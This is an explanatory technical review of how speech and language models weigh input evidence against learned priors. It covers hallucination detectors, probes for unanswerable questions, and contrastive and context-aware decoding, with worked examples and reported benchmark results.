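Whether a model should correct the text it is given depends on the task. When it transcribes, translates, summarizes or copies, its job is to report the text, and silently correcting an error is a failure. If a speaker says that Canberra is in Austria, the correct transcript keeps the error. But someone who asks for the highest safe dose of a drug wants the true figure, and the document is only evidence about it.

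For such questions, Bayes' rule applies to two answers as it did to two transcripts. The document's answer is more probable only if the text favours it more strongly than the prior favours the model's own answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives its own answer a prior of 0.9 and the document's answer 0.02, a ratio of 45 to 1. Suppose also that the document is a good reference book, which prints the true figure 95% of the time. If the model's answer were true, the book would print this particular wrong figure perhaps once in 1,000 cases. The evidence is then 950 to 1 for the document's answer, and after combining it with the prior, the model should prefer that answer by about 21 to 1. Now suppose the document is an anonymous web page, and such a page would have a 1 in 10 chance of carrying this false figure because somebody is spreading it. If everything else stays the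 same, the evidence is only 9.5 to 1 for the document's answer, and the model should keep its own answer by nearly 5 to 1.

By this standard, some of the answers scored as errors in ClashEval were reasonable. The altered documents carried no sign of tampering, and a dose 1.5 times too high doesn't look absurd. A careful person who read the same page and only vaguely remembered the correct dose might also have accepted it. The result is stronger evidence that relying on a single document is dangerous than that the models have poor judgement.

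When a user wants a report of what a text says, a model should not use its prior. For other tasks, it should weigh how reliable the source is, how often its answers are right at that level of confidence, and how much could have changed since its training. Context-aware decoding can't weigh these factors by itself, because it strengthens the document's influence on the output whether the document is true or false.

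A model should also check whether its sources are independent. If ten web pages copy one press release, counting them separately makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. The right response to a disagreement depends on its kind. If one page is out of date, the model should use the newer one, but if two pages express different opinions, it should report both. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) provides examples for testing this, with up to ten Google results per query and human labels for the kind of conflict among them. Where a mistake could hurt someone, as with a dose, the model can give both figures and tell the user that they disagree.

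## Can one detect that a model has ignored its input?

Whether an output is correct does not show whether it depended on the input. A speech recogniser that writes "fonder" after "absence makes the heart grow" may be right even if a cough drowned out the last word. Writing "this guy" for "the sky" is an error, even though the recogniser followed the sound closely.

| | Depended on the input | Didn't depend on it |
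|---|---|---|
| Correct | a clearly spoken word | "fonder" under a cough |
| Wrong | "this guy" for "the sky" | "thank you" over the hum of a fan |

Comparing an output with the correct transcript shows whether the output is wrong. Researchers test whether it depended on the audio by changing the audio and seeing how the output changes, if at all. In everyday use nobody has the correct transcript, so a detector must use other signals, such as the model's confidence or its internal activations.

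### How much did a word depend on its sound?

In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the stretch of audio containing a word with silence and measured how much the word's probability fell. They used an alignment program to find where each word began and ended.

The original run and the edited run both give the decoder the same earlier words, taken from the correct transcript, so only the audio differs. For each token of the word, the drop in log probability is

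Δ = log p(token | earlier words, original audio) − log p(token | earlier words, edited audio)

Zhao and colleagues used nearly the same formula for images, but they removed the whole image instead of one small part. The Acoustic Evidence Contribution (AEC) is the average drop over the word's K tokens:

AEC = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_K) / K

Suppose a word has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 in the original run and 0.3 and 0.4 in the edited run. The ratios are 3 and 2, their logarithms are 1.10 and 0.69, and the AEC is the average of those logarithms, 0.90. Undoing the logarithm gives about 2.45, so the word's own sound made its tokens 2.45 times as probable on (geometric) average. Sailor and colleagues call a contribution high if this factor is above 2.

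If a one-token word has a probability above 0.5 without its sound, adding the sound can't double that probability, because a probability can't exceed 1. Correctly transcribed words with low scores are therefore mostly ones that the model could predict from the rest of the recording.

The researchers tested six recognisers on 8,927 words and short phrases from audiobooks, meetings and TED talks. The factor exceeded 2 for 69.8% of the words and phrases whose sound they had removed, but for only 1.33% of untouched words at least two places away. The measure therefore responds to the right stretch of audio. The table covers single words and averages the three collections.

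| Recogniser | Correct words with a factor of 2 or less | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 33.1% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 33.8% | 7.2% |
| Whisper-v3 | 36.4% | 9.8% |
| Voxtral Small | 37.5% | 9.1% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 | 43.7% | 5.2% |
| MERaLiON-3-ASR | 48.7% | 8.1% |

Between 33% and 49% of correct words depended only weakly on their own sound. This share had no evident relation to the word error rate, with a rank correlation of 0.03 across the 18 combinations of recogniser and collection. Granite had the lowest error rate but the second-highest share of weakly dependent words. A recogniser's error rate therefore does not indicate how closely it follows the audio.

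Sailor and colleagues also let the recognisers transcribe the edited recordings freely, and sorted the correct words into five equal groups by AEC. The recognisers still wrote 76–83% of the words in the lowest group, although silence had replaced them, and about 1% of those in the highest. A recogniser that restores a word lost to a cough could also insert an expected word that the speaker left out.

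A low score shows that the model didn't need the word's own stretch of audio. As Sailor and colleagues point out, this doesn't prove that the word came from context alone. Sound and context may each be enough to produce "fonder", so the model could still output the word without one of them, even if it used both when it had them. Some of the word's sound may also remain in the recording, because speakers start to shape one sound before they finish the last, and the marked boundaries can be slightly off.

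The method also needs the correct transcript, and it cannot score inserted words, because an invented word has no stretch of audio to replace. It can therefore be used to audit a recogniser, but not to detect when one transcribes silence as "thank you".

### Finding hallucinations without the correct transcript

Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, compared detectors on Whisper large-v3's transcripts in HALAS, where people had marked the hallucinations by ear. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged transcripts that really contain a hallucination) and recall (the share of hallucinations that the detector flags):

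F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They also report the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random transcript with a hallucination higher than a random transcript without one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| What the detector uses | Correct transcript needed? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's own three scores | no | 23.6% |
| A language model's judgement | no | 32.8% |
| Features of the text | no | 37.7% |
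| Whisper's decoder activations | no | 65.5% |
| A language model's judgement | yes | 58.7% |
| Features of the text | yes | 62.8% |
| Text features and activations together | yes | 68.3% |

Whisper's three scores (average log probability, compression ratio and no-speech probability) were worse at detecting hallucinations than simply flagging every transcript. Across all of HALAS, 23.8% of transcripts contain hallucinations, so flagging every transcript would give an F1 of 38%. The share seems to be lower in the test portion, at roughly 15–18%, but flagging every transcript there would still give an F1 of 26–30%.

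The text features include characters per second and a list of Whisper's known stock phrases. A check for listed phrases had an AUC of 77.6% with the correct transcript but only 53.8%, close to guessing, without it. People on an earnings call often say "thank you", so a listed phrase is weak evidence by itself.

The best detector without a transcript was a small neural network that takes as input the activations from two of the decoder's middle layers at every token. The paper reports a test AUC of 87.6% and a test F1 of 65.5%, but these figures match its cross-validation results on the training data. Its table of test results gives 85.0% and 62.1%. Even on the lower figures, the network does about as well as the text classifier that has the correct transcript, which is a strong result for a detector without one.

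Jasiński and colleagues then compared the hallucinations found by the activation network with those found by the text classifier and the language model when these two had the correct transcript. All three detectors caught the same 39% of hallucinations, mostly invented phrases of several words. All three missed another 12%, almost all of them single function words such as "was" or "the". The language model was worst at one-word hallucinations, with a recall of 40%. The activation network did best on clips longer than eight seconds, where its recall rose to 75%.

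These scores would be much worse on ordinary recordings, because the clips in HALAS were chosen as likely to contain errors. The test results imply that the activation network flags about 9% of clean transcripts. In the AphasiaBank interviews, 1.4% of segments contained a hallucination. At those rates, about nine in ten flags would be false alarms. The network could still save a human reviewer a lot of time, but a program that deleted every flagged transcript would mostly delete good ones.

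### Why confidence and repeated sampling miss firm mistakes

Whisper's average log probability is a poor test of whether a model has ignored its input, because the model can give the first word of a stock phrase a low probability and the remaining words probabilities close to 1. In the beam search example, "thank" had a probability of only 0.25, yet the average for "thank you" is −0.51, well above Whisper's cut-off of −1.

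Corpataux, Scius-Bertrand and Wolf (2026), in *Detecting Whisper Hallucinations with Local Confidence Contrasts*, look for hallucinations using Local Confidence Drop, which measures sudden dips in confidence between neighbouring tokens. A classifier that combined this measure with other features of the context reached an average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) of 64% on FLEURS, a multilingual speech collection, and consistently beat their baseline.

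Another approach is to sample several outputs and see whether they agree. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and calculates

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of samples in one group. Ten samples with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

But samples can agree either because the audio clearly supports one answer or because it supports none and the prior strongly favors one. A prior that gives one false answer a probability of 0.98 will produce it in all ten samples 82% of the time. Sampling measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, not whether evidence or training concentrated them. Sampling works better when the prior is spread over many texts, which is why Koenecke and colleagues could find invented sentences by running Whisper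 twice.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this weakness in text models that answered trivia and science questions from memory. They separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 82–92% on the varying errors and 36–54% on the consistent ones. The low AUC on consistent errors follows almost by definition, since these errors have an entropy of about zero and no correct answer can score lower. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many consistent ones or slightly more.

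Probes also did worse on the consistent errors, with AUCs of 75–86% compared with 86–96% on the varying ones. Adding a probe on a second model that read the same answer raised the range to 81–93%. The second model helps because consistent errors tend to be specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors.

### Questions that the recording doesn't answer

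Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, asked models written questions about spoken passages. For some questions, the passage didn't contain the answer and the right response was to decline. They tested Qwen2-Audio, which takes in the audio directly, and a two-step system in which Whisper transcribes the passage and a text model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers from the transcript.

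The table shows how often each system answered an unanswerable question after an instruction to decline when the audio lacked the information.

| Questions and speech | Qwen2-Audio | Whisper, then text model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from a model, synthetic speech | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Questions from people, synthetic speech | 78.6% | 11.1% |
| The same questions, human speech | 72.2% | 65.9% |

The other rows undermined the researchers' explanation of the first row, which was that Qwen2-Audio had heard the information it needed but reasoned badly. They had inferred this because the two-step system could tell from a transcript that the answer was missing, so the information was in the audio. Qwen2-Audio did far worse on questions that people had written to look answerable, although the passages and their lengths also changed between the first two rows. The last two rows are a cleaner comparison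 because they use the same 126 unanswerable questions about the same passages.

The jump from 11.1% to 65.9% must start in the transcription step, since the text model never receives the audio. The synthetic voice was easy for Whisper to transcribe, but on human recordings it turned "Monterey" into "Ontario" and "Khanbaliq" into "Can Balik". To decline correctly, the text model has to detect that a name or detail in the question never occurs in the transcript. When names are often misspelt, a missing name is hard to tell from a garbled one, and the transcript doesn't mark which words Whisper transcribed with low confidence. This plausibly explains how the errors led to invented answers, but Nesterenko and colleagues didn't test it directly.

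They then tried to predict, before Qwen2-Audio wrote anything, which unanswerable questions it would answer anyway. Their probe uses the activations at the last position of the prompt, after the model has processed both the recording and the question. Its AUC was 77.3%, while semantic entropy over ten samples was at chance (50.6%). For 92% of the questions, the model either answered in all ten samples or declined in all ten. Entropy can't separate consistent refusals from consistently invented answers, because it is low for both. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in a text model, whose consistent refusals pushed sampling scores below chance.

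The probe worked only with activations taken from the right place. Averages over the audio positions were almost useless, which suggests that the warning sign lies in how the model relates the question to the recording.

The probe result is promising but uncertain. The model tended to decline only 25 of the 235 questions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 67.1% to 86.3%. The result also comes from the best of 16 versions of the probe, although several others scored between 73% and 77%. The researchers trained and tested the probe only on unanswerable questions, so before using it to block answers, a developer would need to know how often it also blocks answers to questions that the recording does answer.

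### Do speech detectors work on other models and recordings?

A probe can be very accurate if the test is easy. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the decoder's activations at the end token. The probes told good transcripts from bad ones with 93.4% accuracy on audiobooks and 88.1% on Common Voice for Whisper, and 70.2% and 83.6% for Qwen2-Audio. The paper calls the bad transcripts hallucinations, but the researchers chose them for their high word error rates and compared them with perfect transcripts, leaving out the many in between. The probes may therefore have learned to detect failed transcription of any kind.

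Glazer and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish speech from other sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. The probes were 100% accurate in layers 10 to 28 of the decoder. The decoder's activations may therefore indicate that nobody is speaking even as it writes a sentence, but the probes could have relied on other differences. The speech and the other sounds came from different collections, and activations at the end token also reflect the text that the decoder has just written, so a probe could score well by recognising a stock phrase. In HALAS, where every clip contains speech, the best linear probes reached an AUC of only 82%.

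The researchers trained new probes for each model, so these results don't show that a probe trained on one model works on another. It generally can't, because the same position in two networks' activations may not represent the same thing. A developer can use the same method on a new model, but has to collect labelled examples and train a new probe.

Attention offers a more interpretable signal. When a recogniser works properly, some of its attention heads move steadily through the recording as the text grows. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, noticed that during a hallucination this attention can fall back to the start of the audio and stay there. For each head, they measured how similar its attention was from one token to the next, how widely it spread over the audio and over the text,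 and what share of it went to the audio:

audio share = attention to audio / (attention to audio + attention to text written so far)

They trained a simple classifier on these numbers using 40,000 clips from VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches. An automatic rule labelled the hallucinations. On a hand-checked sample, 97.9% of the rule's labels were right, but it found only 44.3% of the hallucinations, so the scores mostly concern severe cases. The table gives F1 for a classifier that uses only the audio share and for the model's average uncertainty about each token.

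| Model | Speeches, attention | Speeches, uncertainty | Phone calls, attention | Phone calls, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral-3B | 64% | 42% | 52% | 55% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 56% | 50% | 45% | 58% |

Attention was a better signal of hallucination than plain uncertainty on speeches like those in training, but a worse one on phone calls. For Qwen2-Audio, the attention classifier flagged 67% of the calls, though only 20.6% contained hallucinations by the automatic rule. Waldendorf and colleagues mainly blame the cut-off, because the area under the precision–recall curve was about the same on both kinds of recording. But a high area is easier to reach when hallucinations are common, and a random detector would get about 3% on the speeches and 21% on the calls. The classifier therefore probably also got worse at ranking recordings by how likely they were to contain hallucinations.

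Using fewer heads helped. For Voxtral, a classifier with 99 features did slightly worse on speeches than one with 300, but better on phone calls.

The classifiers didn't transfer from transcription to translation. On translated speech, those trained on transcripts flagged 84–90% of the outputs as hallucinations, although the researchers had labelled only the worst 5% that way. Classifiers trained on translations did much better, and the most informative heads for the two tasks overlapped by only 8–32%. The researchers left transfer between models for future work.

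### Detectors for text models with documents

A detector can use the activations of a different model from the one that wrote the answer. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) give the documents, the question and the finished answer to a separate model, the observer, and train a linear probe on the observer's activations. The method therefore works on answers from closed models, whose activations outsiders can't access.

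Four observers gave AUCs of 87.9–89.4% on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked content that the source documents didn't support. Asking the same observers directly whether anything was unsupported gave AUCs of 41.8–72.8%. This comparison used only one prompt, so better wording might narrow the gap.

Transfer to new models was good. The researchers left each of the six answering models out of the training data in turn, and their results imply that this lowered AUC by at most about 2 percentage points. However, all six models date from 2023. Transfer to HaluEval, another collection, was uneven, with AUCs of 83.7–94.3% for question answering but 64.3–70.4% for summaries. The cut-off was again a problem on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which contained unsupported content, and the largest observer's F1 on them was only about 40%.

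A detector can still work on new documents if the model stays the same. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* found that detectors trained on passages chosen to contain the answer also worked on passages from a search program. The paper's own detector had AUCs of 89.1% and 91.1% on two models without retraining.

An observer who sees only the finished text can judge whether the documents support an answer, but can't tell how the model arrived at it. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) focus on cases where a model could have produced the same text from memory or from the document. They ran nine models with and without a passage and compared the activations. A classifier could use the difference to distinguish passages the model had probably seen in training from newer ones, with AUCs of 71–95%.

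Evidence that a model saw a passage in training is only a proxy for whether it ignored its input. A model that has seen the passage could answer from memory, but it may still have used the copy in its input. The paper states that its method can't identify the source of any single answer. The method also did no better than chance on MIMIR, another benchmark for detecting training data.

*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) proposes a method that needs only one run. It measures what share of an activation lies in directions that barely affect the next word, and uses that share to estimate how much the model relies on the supplied text.

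Even a perfect test of reliance on memory wouldn't detect every false answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that hidden activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and that false answers built on strong learned associations look much like true ones. This is a serious problem for fact-checking, but it matters less in transcription, where a detector should find phrases that the model recalled but nobody said.

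Removing the evidence is the most direct test for text as well. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, deleted examples that were needed to solve linguistic puzzles. The models rarely declined to answer and were often still correct. The correct answers may have come from memorized puzzles, prior knowledge of the language, or inference from the remaining examples, and the deletion alone can't show which.

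## Can the prior be subtracted while the model writes?

Sailor and colleagues measured how much a speech recogniser had used the audio by comparing a word's probability with and without it. Contrastive decoding makes a similar comparison while the model is writing and uses it to choose the next token, with no training needed. It makes older models follow documents much more closely, but much of the gain reported for images comes from other changes that researchers made at the same time.

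### What the subtraction rewards

At every step, the program runs the model with the same earlier tokens on two inputs: the real input x and a damaged or missing one, x̃. It gives each possible token y a score:

score(y) = (1 + α) log p(y | x) − α log p(y | x̃)

The number α sets the strength of the subtraction, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Rearranging the terms shows what the score rewards:

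score(y) = log p(y | x) + α log [p(y | x) / p(y | x̃)]

The second term is positive for tokens that are more likely given the real input than the damaged one, and negative for the rest. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of decoding methods, uses an equivalent formula to define the whole family of methods, regardless of where the second set of scores comes from.

If x̃ is missing altogether, p(y | x̃) is the prior, p(y). Bayes' rule then turns the ratio into p(x | y) / p(x). Dropping p(x), which is the same for every token, gives

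score(y) = log p(y) + (1 + α) log p(x | y)

The prior keeps its weight of 1, while the weight on the evidence rises to 1 + α. The old language-model scale raised the weight on the prior instead. In the earlier example, the prior favoured "thank you" over an empty transcript by 5 to 1, and the recording favoured the empty transcript by 4 to 1. With α = 1, the evidence counts as 16 to 1, so the empty transcript wins by 3.2 to 1. This counts the same evidence twice, which helps only if the model had given it too little weight.

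Researchers usually damage the input instead of removing it. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, added noise to a picture of a black banana. As they added more noise, "black" became less probable and the model increasingly favoured "yellow" and "green". The table uses invented probabilities for that picture. With α = 1 and the logarithms undone, a token's score is the square of its probability with the original image, divided by its probability with the noisy one.

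| Token | Real image | Noisy image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| black | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| purple | 0.002 | 0.000001 | 4.00 |

"Black" now beats "yellow" by about 4.5 to 1. But "purple" beats both, although the model gave it almost no chance with either image. To prevent this, most versions add a plausibility rule, which keeps a token only if

p(y | x) ≥ β × the highest probability of any token given x

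With β = 0.1, the cut-off here is 0.05, which removes "purple". Li, Holtzman and colleagues used this kind of constraint in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which contrasted a large language model with a small one. Others later applied the idea to damaged inputs.

The rule also limits what the method can correct. In the earlier example of the five-legged dog, "four" was 50 times as probable as "five", so the rule would discard "five" before the prior was subtracted.

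### Whisper with noise, silence and a time shift

*Whisper-CD* (Ahn, Chae and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to long recordings. It makes three damaged versions of each 30-second segment: one with added noise, one replaced by silence, and one with the first seven seconds cut off and silence added at the end. The third version is meant to capture errors at the boundaries between segments. It then averages the model's outputs for the three versions and subtracts the average. The table gives word error rates in per cent, all with greedy decoding.

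| Collection | Turbo | Turbo, subtraction | Large-v3 | Large-v3, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAAL (interviews) | 38.75 | 14.43 | 208.76 | 45.77 |
| VoxPopuli | 30.63 | 25.71 | 44.95 | 19.86 |
| Earnings-22 | 33.25 | 16.16 | 520.94 | 57.08 |
| TED-LIUM (talks) | 12.93 | 10.11 | 66.42 | 25.62 |
| REV-16 (podcasts) | 19.82 | 14.81 | 173.69 | 21.38 |

The subtraction helped in every case, but the error rates were very high to begin with. Ahn and colleagues gave Whisper its earlier text as context and switched off its retries, so one loop could spoil much of a recording. They report that the earlier text alone added more than 190 points to large-v3's error rate on CORAAL and more than 500 on Earnings-22. Without it, the rates must have been below 19% and 21%, far lower than with the subtraction. Leaving out the earlier text is therefore simpler and more effective for large-v3, but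 they wanted to keep it because it can contain useful clues.

The results for turbo are more convincing, although for at least three collections they use the α that worked best on that collection. With α = 1 for all three, the error rates were still lower than without subtraction, at 14.43% on CORAAL, 17.70% on Earnings-22 and 11.65% on TED-LIUM. Beam search lowered turbo's error rate on CORAAL to 22.65% but raised it on TED-LIUM to 17.50%.

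The results also depend on which damaged version is subtracted. Subtracting only the silent version raised the error rate on TED-LIUM from 12.93% to 21.62%. On Earnings-22, subtracting only the shifted version gave an error rate of 15.54%, slightly better than subtracting all three.

The formula also suggests that the method can't do much when a segment is silent. Adding silence to the segment or shifting it changes almost nothing, and adding noise scaled to its volume changes little. The real and damaged inputs then give nearly the same probabilities, so the ratio is close to 1 and "thank you" remains the most likely output. Ahn and colleagues tested recordings that consist mostly of speech, so we can't tell from their error rates whether this happens.

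Each token requires four runs of the decoder instead of one. Even though the program ran them in parallel, turbo took 45% longer to transcribe the same audio. But large-v3 took 43% less time because it wrote shorter loops.

In *Temporal Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to models that answer questions about audio. They blur the recording over time, which weakens brief sounds more than steady ones. They apply the subtraction only when the model is uncertain and relying on the audio, and they report consistent gains on two benchmarks.

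In models that take in both sound and video, one can also override the other. In an example from *MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a model wrongly answered "yes" to a question about a sound because a hammer was visible. The method first prompts the model to say whether the question needs audio, video or both, then uses the probabilities of the three answers to set a separate α for each kind of input. The paper reports improvements of 8.7% and 4.7% on two benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Omni.

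### Subtracting the answer without the document

For text, the second run can leave out the document. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) call this context-aware decoding in *Trusting Your Evidence*. In their example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but when asked how many times Argentina has won, LLaMA still answers "two". The subtraction lowers the score of "two" because the model would have given that answer without the document.

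They tested the method on Longpre and colleagues' questions with swapped answers, on the same questions with the original documents, and on altered proverbs like those in Memo Trap. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers without the subtraction and with it at α = 1.

| Model | Swapped answers | Altered proverbs | Original documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 30 billion parameters | 9.6 → 37.7 | 25.8 → 50.6 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
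| GPT-Neo, 20 billion | 16.1 → 36.8 | 37.1 → 57.3 | 22.8 → 32.1 |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion | 73.0 → 77.1 | 82.0 → 88.7 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

The first two models, which had no training in following instructions, gained a lot. FLAN-T5, which had such training and already followed the documents most of the time, gained much less and got worse on the original documents. Shi and colleagues attribute that loss to its training on those questions. Current models are more like FLAN-T5 in their instruction training, so they probably have less to gain.

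The method also made summaries more faithful. On news articles, LLaMA's score on an automatic test of factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8 with α = 0.5.

### When the prior was right

The subtraction penalises an expected token even when it is correct. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 without the document, no document can make it more than about 1.05 times as probable. A wrong answer that starts near zero can become many times more probable.

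Suppose a vaguely worded document lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.88 and raises that of a wrong one from 0.005 to 0.10. Ordinary decoding still strongly favors the right answer. But subtracting the prior with α = 1 gives the right answer a score of 0.88² / 0.95, or 0.82, and the wrong one a score of 0.10² / 0.005, or 2. The wrong answer therefore wins, even with the plausibility rule at β = 0.1.

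*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) reports a case in which context-aware decoding replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, a model answered "Michael Gambon", both without a document and with one that named him. Context-aware decoding changed the answer to "Richard Harris", the first actor.

Two later versions adjust the strength of the subtraction at each step. AdaCAD uses a larger α when the document changes the model's probabilities more, and CoCoA also considers the model's confidence. Both made the same mistake about Dumbledore. Tao and Agrawal point out that a method that always adjusts the scores, even slightly, can't guarantee that a good answer will stay unchanged.

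Their own method chooses among three options for each token:

1. If the document barely changes the probabilities and the model is confident without it, the program ignores the document.
2. Otherwise, if the model is confident with the document, the program uses ordinary decoding with the document.
3. If neither condition holds, the program uses the subtraction.

The researchers tested this on 900 questions. For 600 of them, the model was already right, and the document either repeated the answer or contained a distracting detail. For the other 300, the model needed the document to correct its answer. The new method kept more of the right answers than the other forms of subtraction and made better use of the helpful documents. The researchers had tuned its thresholds on this kind of question with one of the three models, which gave it some advantage there. They found the third option was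 rarely necessary, so most of the benefit came from deciding whether to use the document at all.

The first option protects the model's own answer whether or not it is correct. All these methods need token probabilities, which the interface for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 didn't provide, so Tao and Agrawal couldn't run them on that model.

### Noisy images and better-aimed damage

Leng and colleagues' visual contrastive decoding uses the noisy image as x̃, with α = 1 and β = 0.1. They tested it mainly on POPE, a set of 27,000 questions that ask whether a given object is in a photograph, half of which have the correct answer "yes". Across three models, F1 was up to 7.4 points higher with the method than without it, using sampling in both cases.

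Noise over the whole image also damages parts that have nothing to do with the question. This matters because some hallucinations come from attending to the wrong object, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrast Where It Matters*. For 136 questions to which LLaVA-1.5 had wrongly answered "yes", they covered the object actually in the image that received the most attention from the model. This corrected 23.5% of the answers, while covering an equally large area elsewhere corrected 2.2%. A model may report a bicycle because it is attending to a motorcycle, and subtracting the prior doesn't directly address that error.

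Their method uses a few attention heads to find the relevant region and covers it in the second image. It then steers the model's attention to that region in both runs. It adds the two outputs when they are similar and subtracts one from the other when they differ a lot. On POPE's questions about COCO, a standard collection of photographs, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 80.58% to 85.92%. Leng and colleagues' method scored 80.22% on the same test, slightly worse than no subtraction.

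Chen and colleagues, who had studied LLaVA-1.5's attention to backgrounds, take the prior from the model's early layers, so they don't need a damaged image. They report gains of up to 6.93 points on POPE. But their system also redirects attention and changes the stored image information, so the gains don't show how much the subtraction contributed.

### Do the gains on images come from the subtraction?

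Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that they don't. Their first explanation is that the subtraction makes a model answer "yes" more often. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's results on two parts of POPE, with greedy decoding in both conditions.

| Questions | "Yes" answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, absent objects chosen at random | 39.2% → 46.4% | 87.1% → 88.6% |
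| GQA, absent objects that would fit the scene | 54.0% → 63.3% | 80.9% → 78.0% |

Accuracy rose where the model had said "yes" too rarely and fell where it already said "yes" too often. The model mostly answered "no" when it saw the noisy image, and subtracting "no" favours "yes". The noise was meant to bring out false "yes" answers for the program to subtract. Yin and colleagues then tried a rule that has nothing to do with the image, changing the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. This reached 89.6% on the COCO questions, better than the subtraction.

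Their second explanation is the plausibility rule. In one example, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% for a phone that wasn't in the picture. Sampling would produce the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, the cut-off is 9.12%, so the rule removes "yes" and turns sampling into greedy decoding, which always gives the right answer here. On the GQA questions, the rule alone produced about three-quarters of LLaVA-1.5's average gain with visual contrastive decoding. Yin and colleagues say it accounts for nearly all of the gains, which is a little too strong for this model.

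The same objection applies to the 2026 method that locates the relevant region, since its main tests also used sampling. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* that greedy decoding alone gives LLaVA-1.5 85.49% accuracy on POPE's COCO questions, less than half a point below the region-locating method's 85.92%.

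Bendre and colleagues extended the criticism to captions. The table shows the percentage of captions that mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the photograph.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling, visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling, plausibility rule alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

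Greedy decoding did best for all three models, and the rule worked better without the subtraction. For LLaVA-1.5, replacing the subtraction with random numbers of similar size lowered the rate from 57.2% to 51.4%.

They also looked at the 257 POPE questions to which LLaVA-1.5 had wrongly answered "yes". Leng and colleagues' subtraction pushed 96.5% of these answers further towards "yes", by almost as much as it pushed the correct ones. This is probably because the noisy image still contains much of the information about which objects are present, so the subtraction cancels that information. A larger α would only strengthen the push. This part of the study covers one model with 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models.

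*CONCOR*, a benchmark by Chen, Li and colleagues (November 2026), offers a partial defence of subtraction. The paper starts from the formula's implication that subtraction helps only if damaging the input lowers the true token's score more than the false token's. It finds that some methods meet this condition much more consistently than others. Leng and colleagues' method raised correct "yes" answers on POPE from 74.36% to 76.64%, but also raised false ones from 8.11% to 10.36%. AvisC raised correct "yes" answers to 76.02% and lowered false ones to 7.04%, which a general shift towards "yes" can't explain.

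AvisC doesn't work everywhere, though. When *Contrast Where It Matters* tested it on longer captions from InstructBLIP, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 56.6% to 71.6%.

The criticisms apply much less to documents and speech. Shi and colleagues' tests with swapped answers and Ahn and colleagues' main tests used greedy decoding both with and without the subtraction, and neither task has yes-or-no answers. But Whisper-CD still needs a comparison with random changes of the same size, because its largest gains came from breaking loops, and random changes might also break them.

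### Re-ranking likely tokens by their sound

Kuang and colleagues use the audio to correct the language model without a damaged input. Their method, likelihood-constrained acoustic reranking, works as follows at each step:

1. It keeps only the tokens that have at least 54.9% of the top token's probability.
2. It averages the encoded audio, giving more weight to the stretches that the model is attending to.
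3. It passes this average through the model's own output layer, which gives every token a score for how well it fits the sound.
4. It writes whichever of the remaining tokens fits best.

The researchers tested it on the 8,800 failures they had collected from four LLM-based recognisers, such as translating the speaker or obeying a spoken instruction. It removed between 38.8% and 57.1% of them, according to an automatic detector. When the researchers compared the 3,997 corrected transcripts with what the speakers had said, only 28.8% were faithful (no more than a tenth of the content was wrong). Another 52.0% contained ordinary recognition errors, and the remaining 19% still contained hallucinations. Overall, about 13% of the failures became faithful transcripts.

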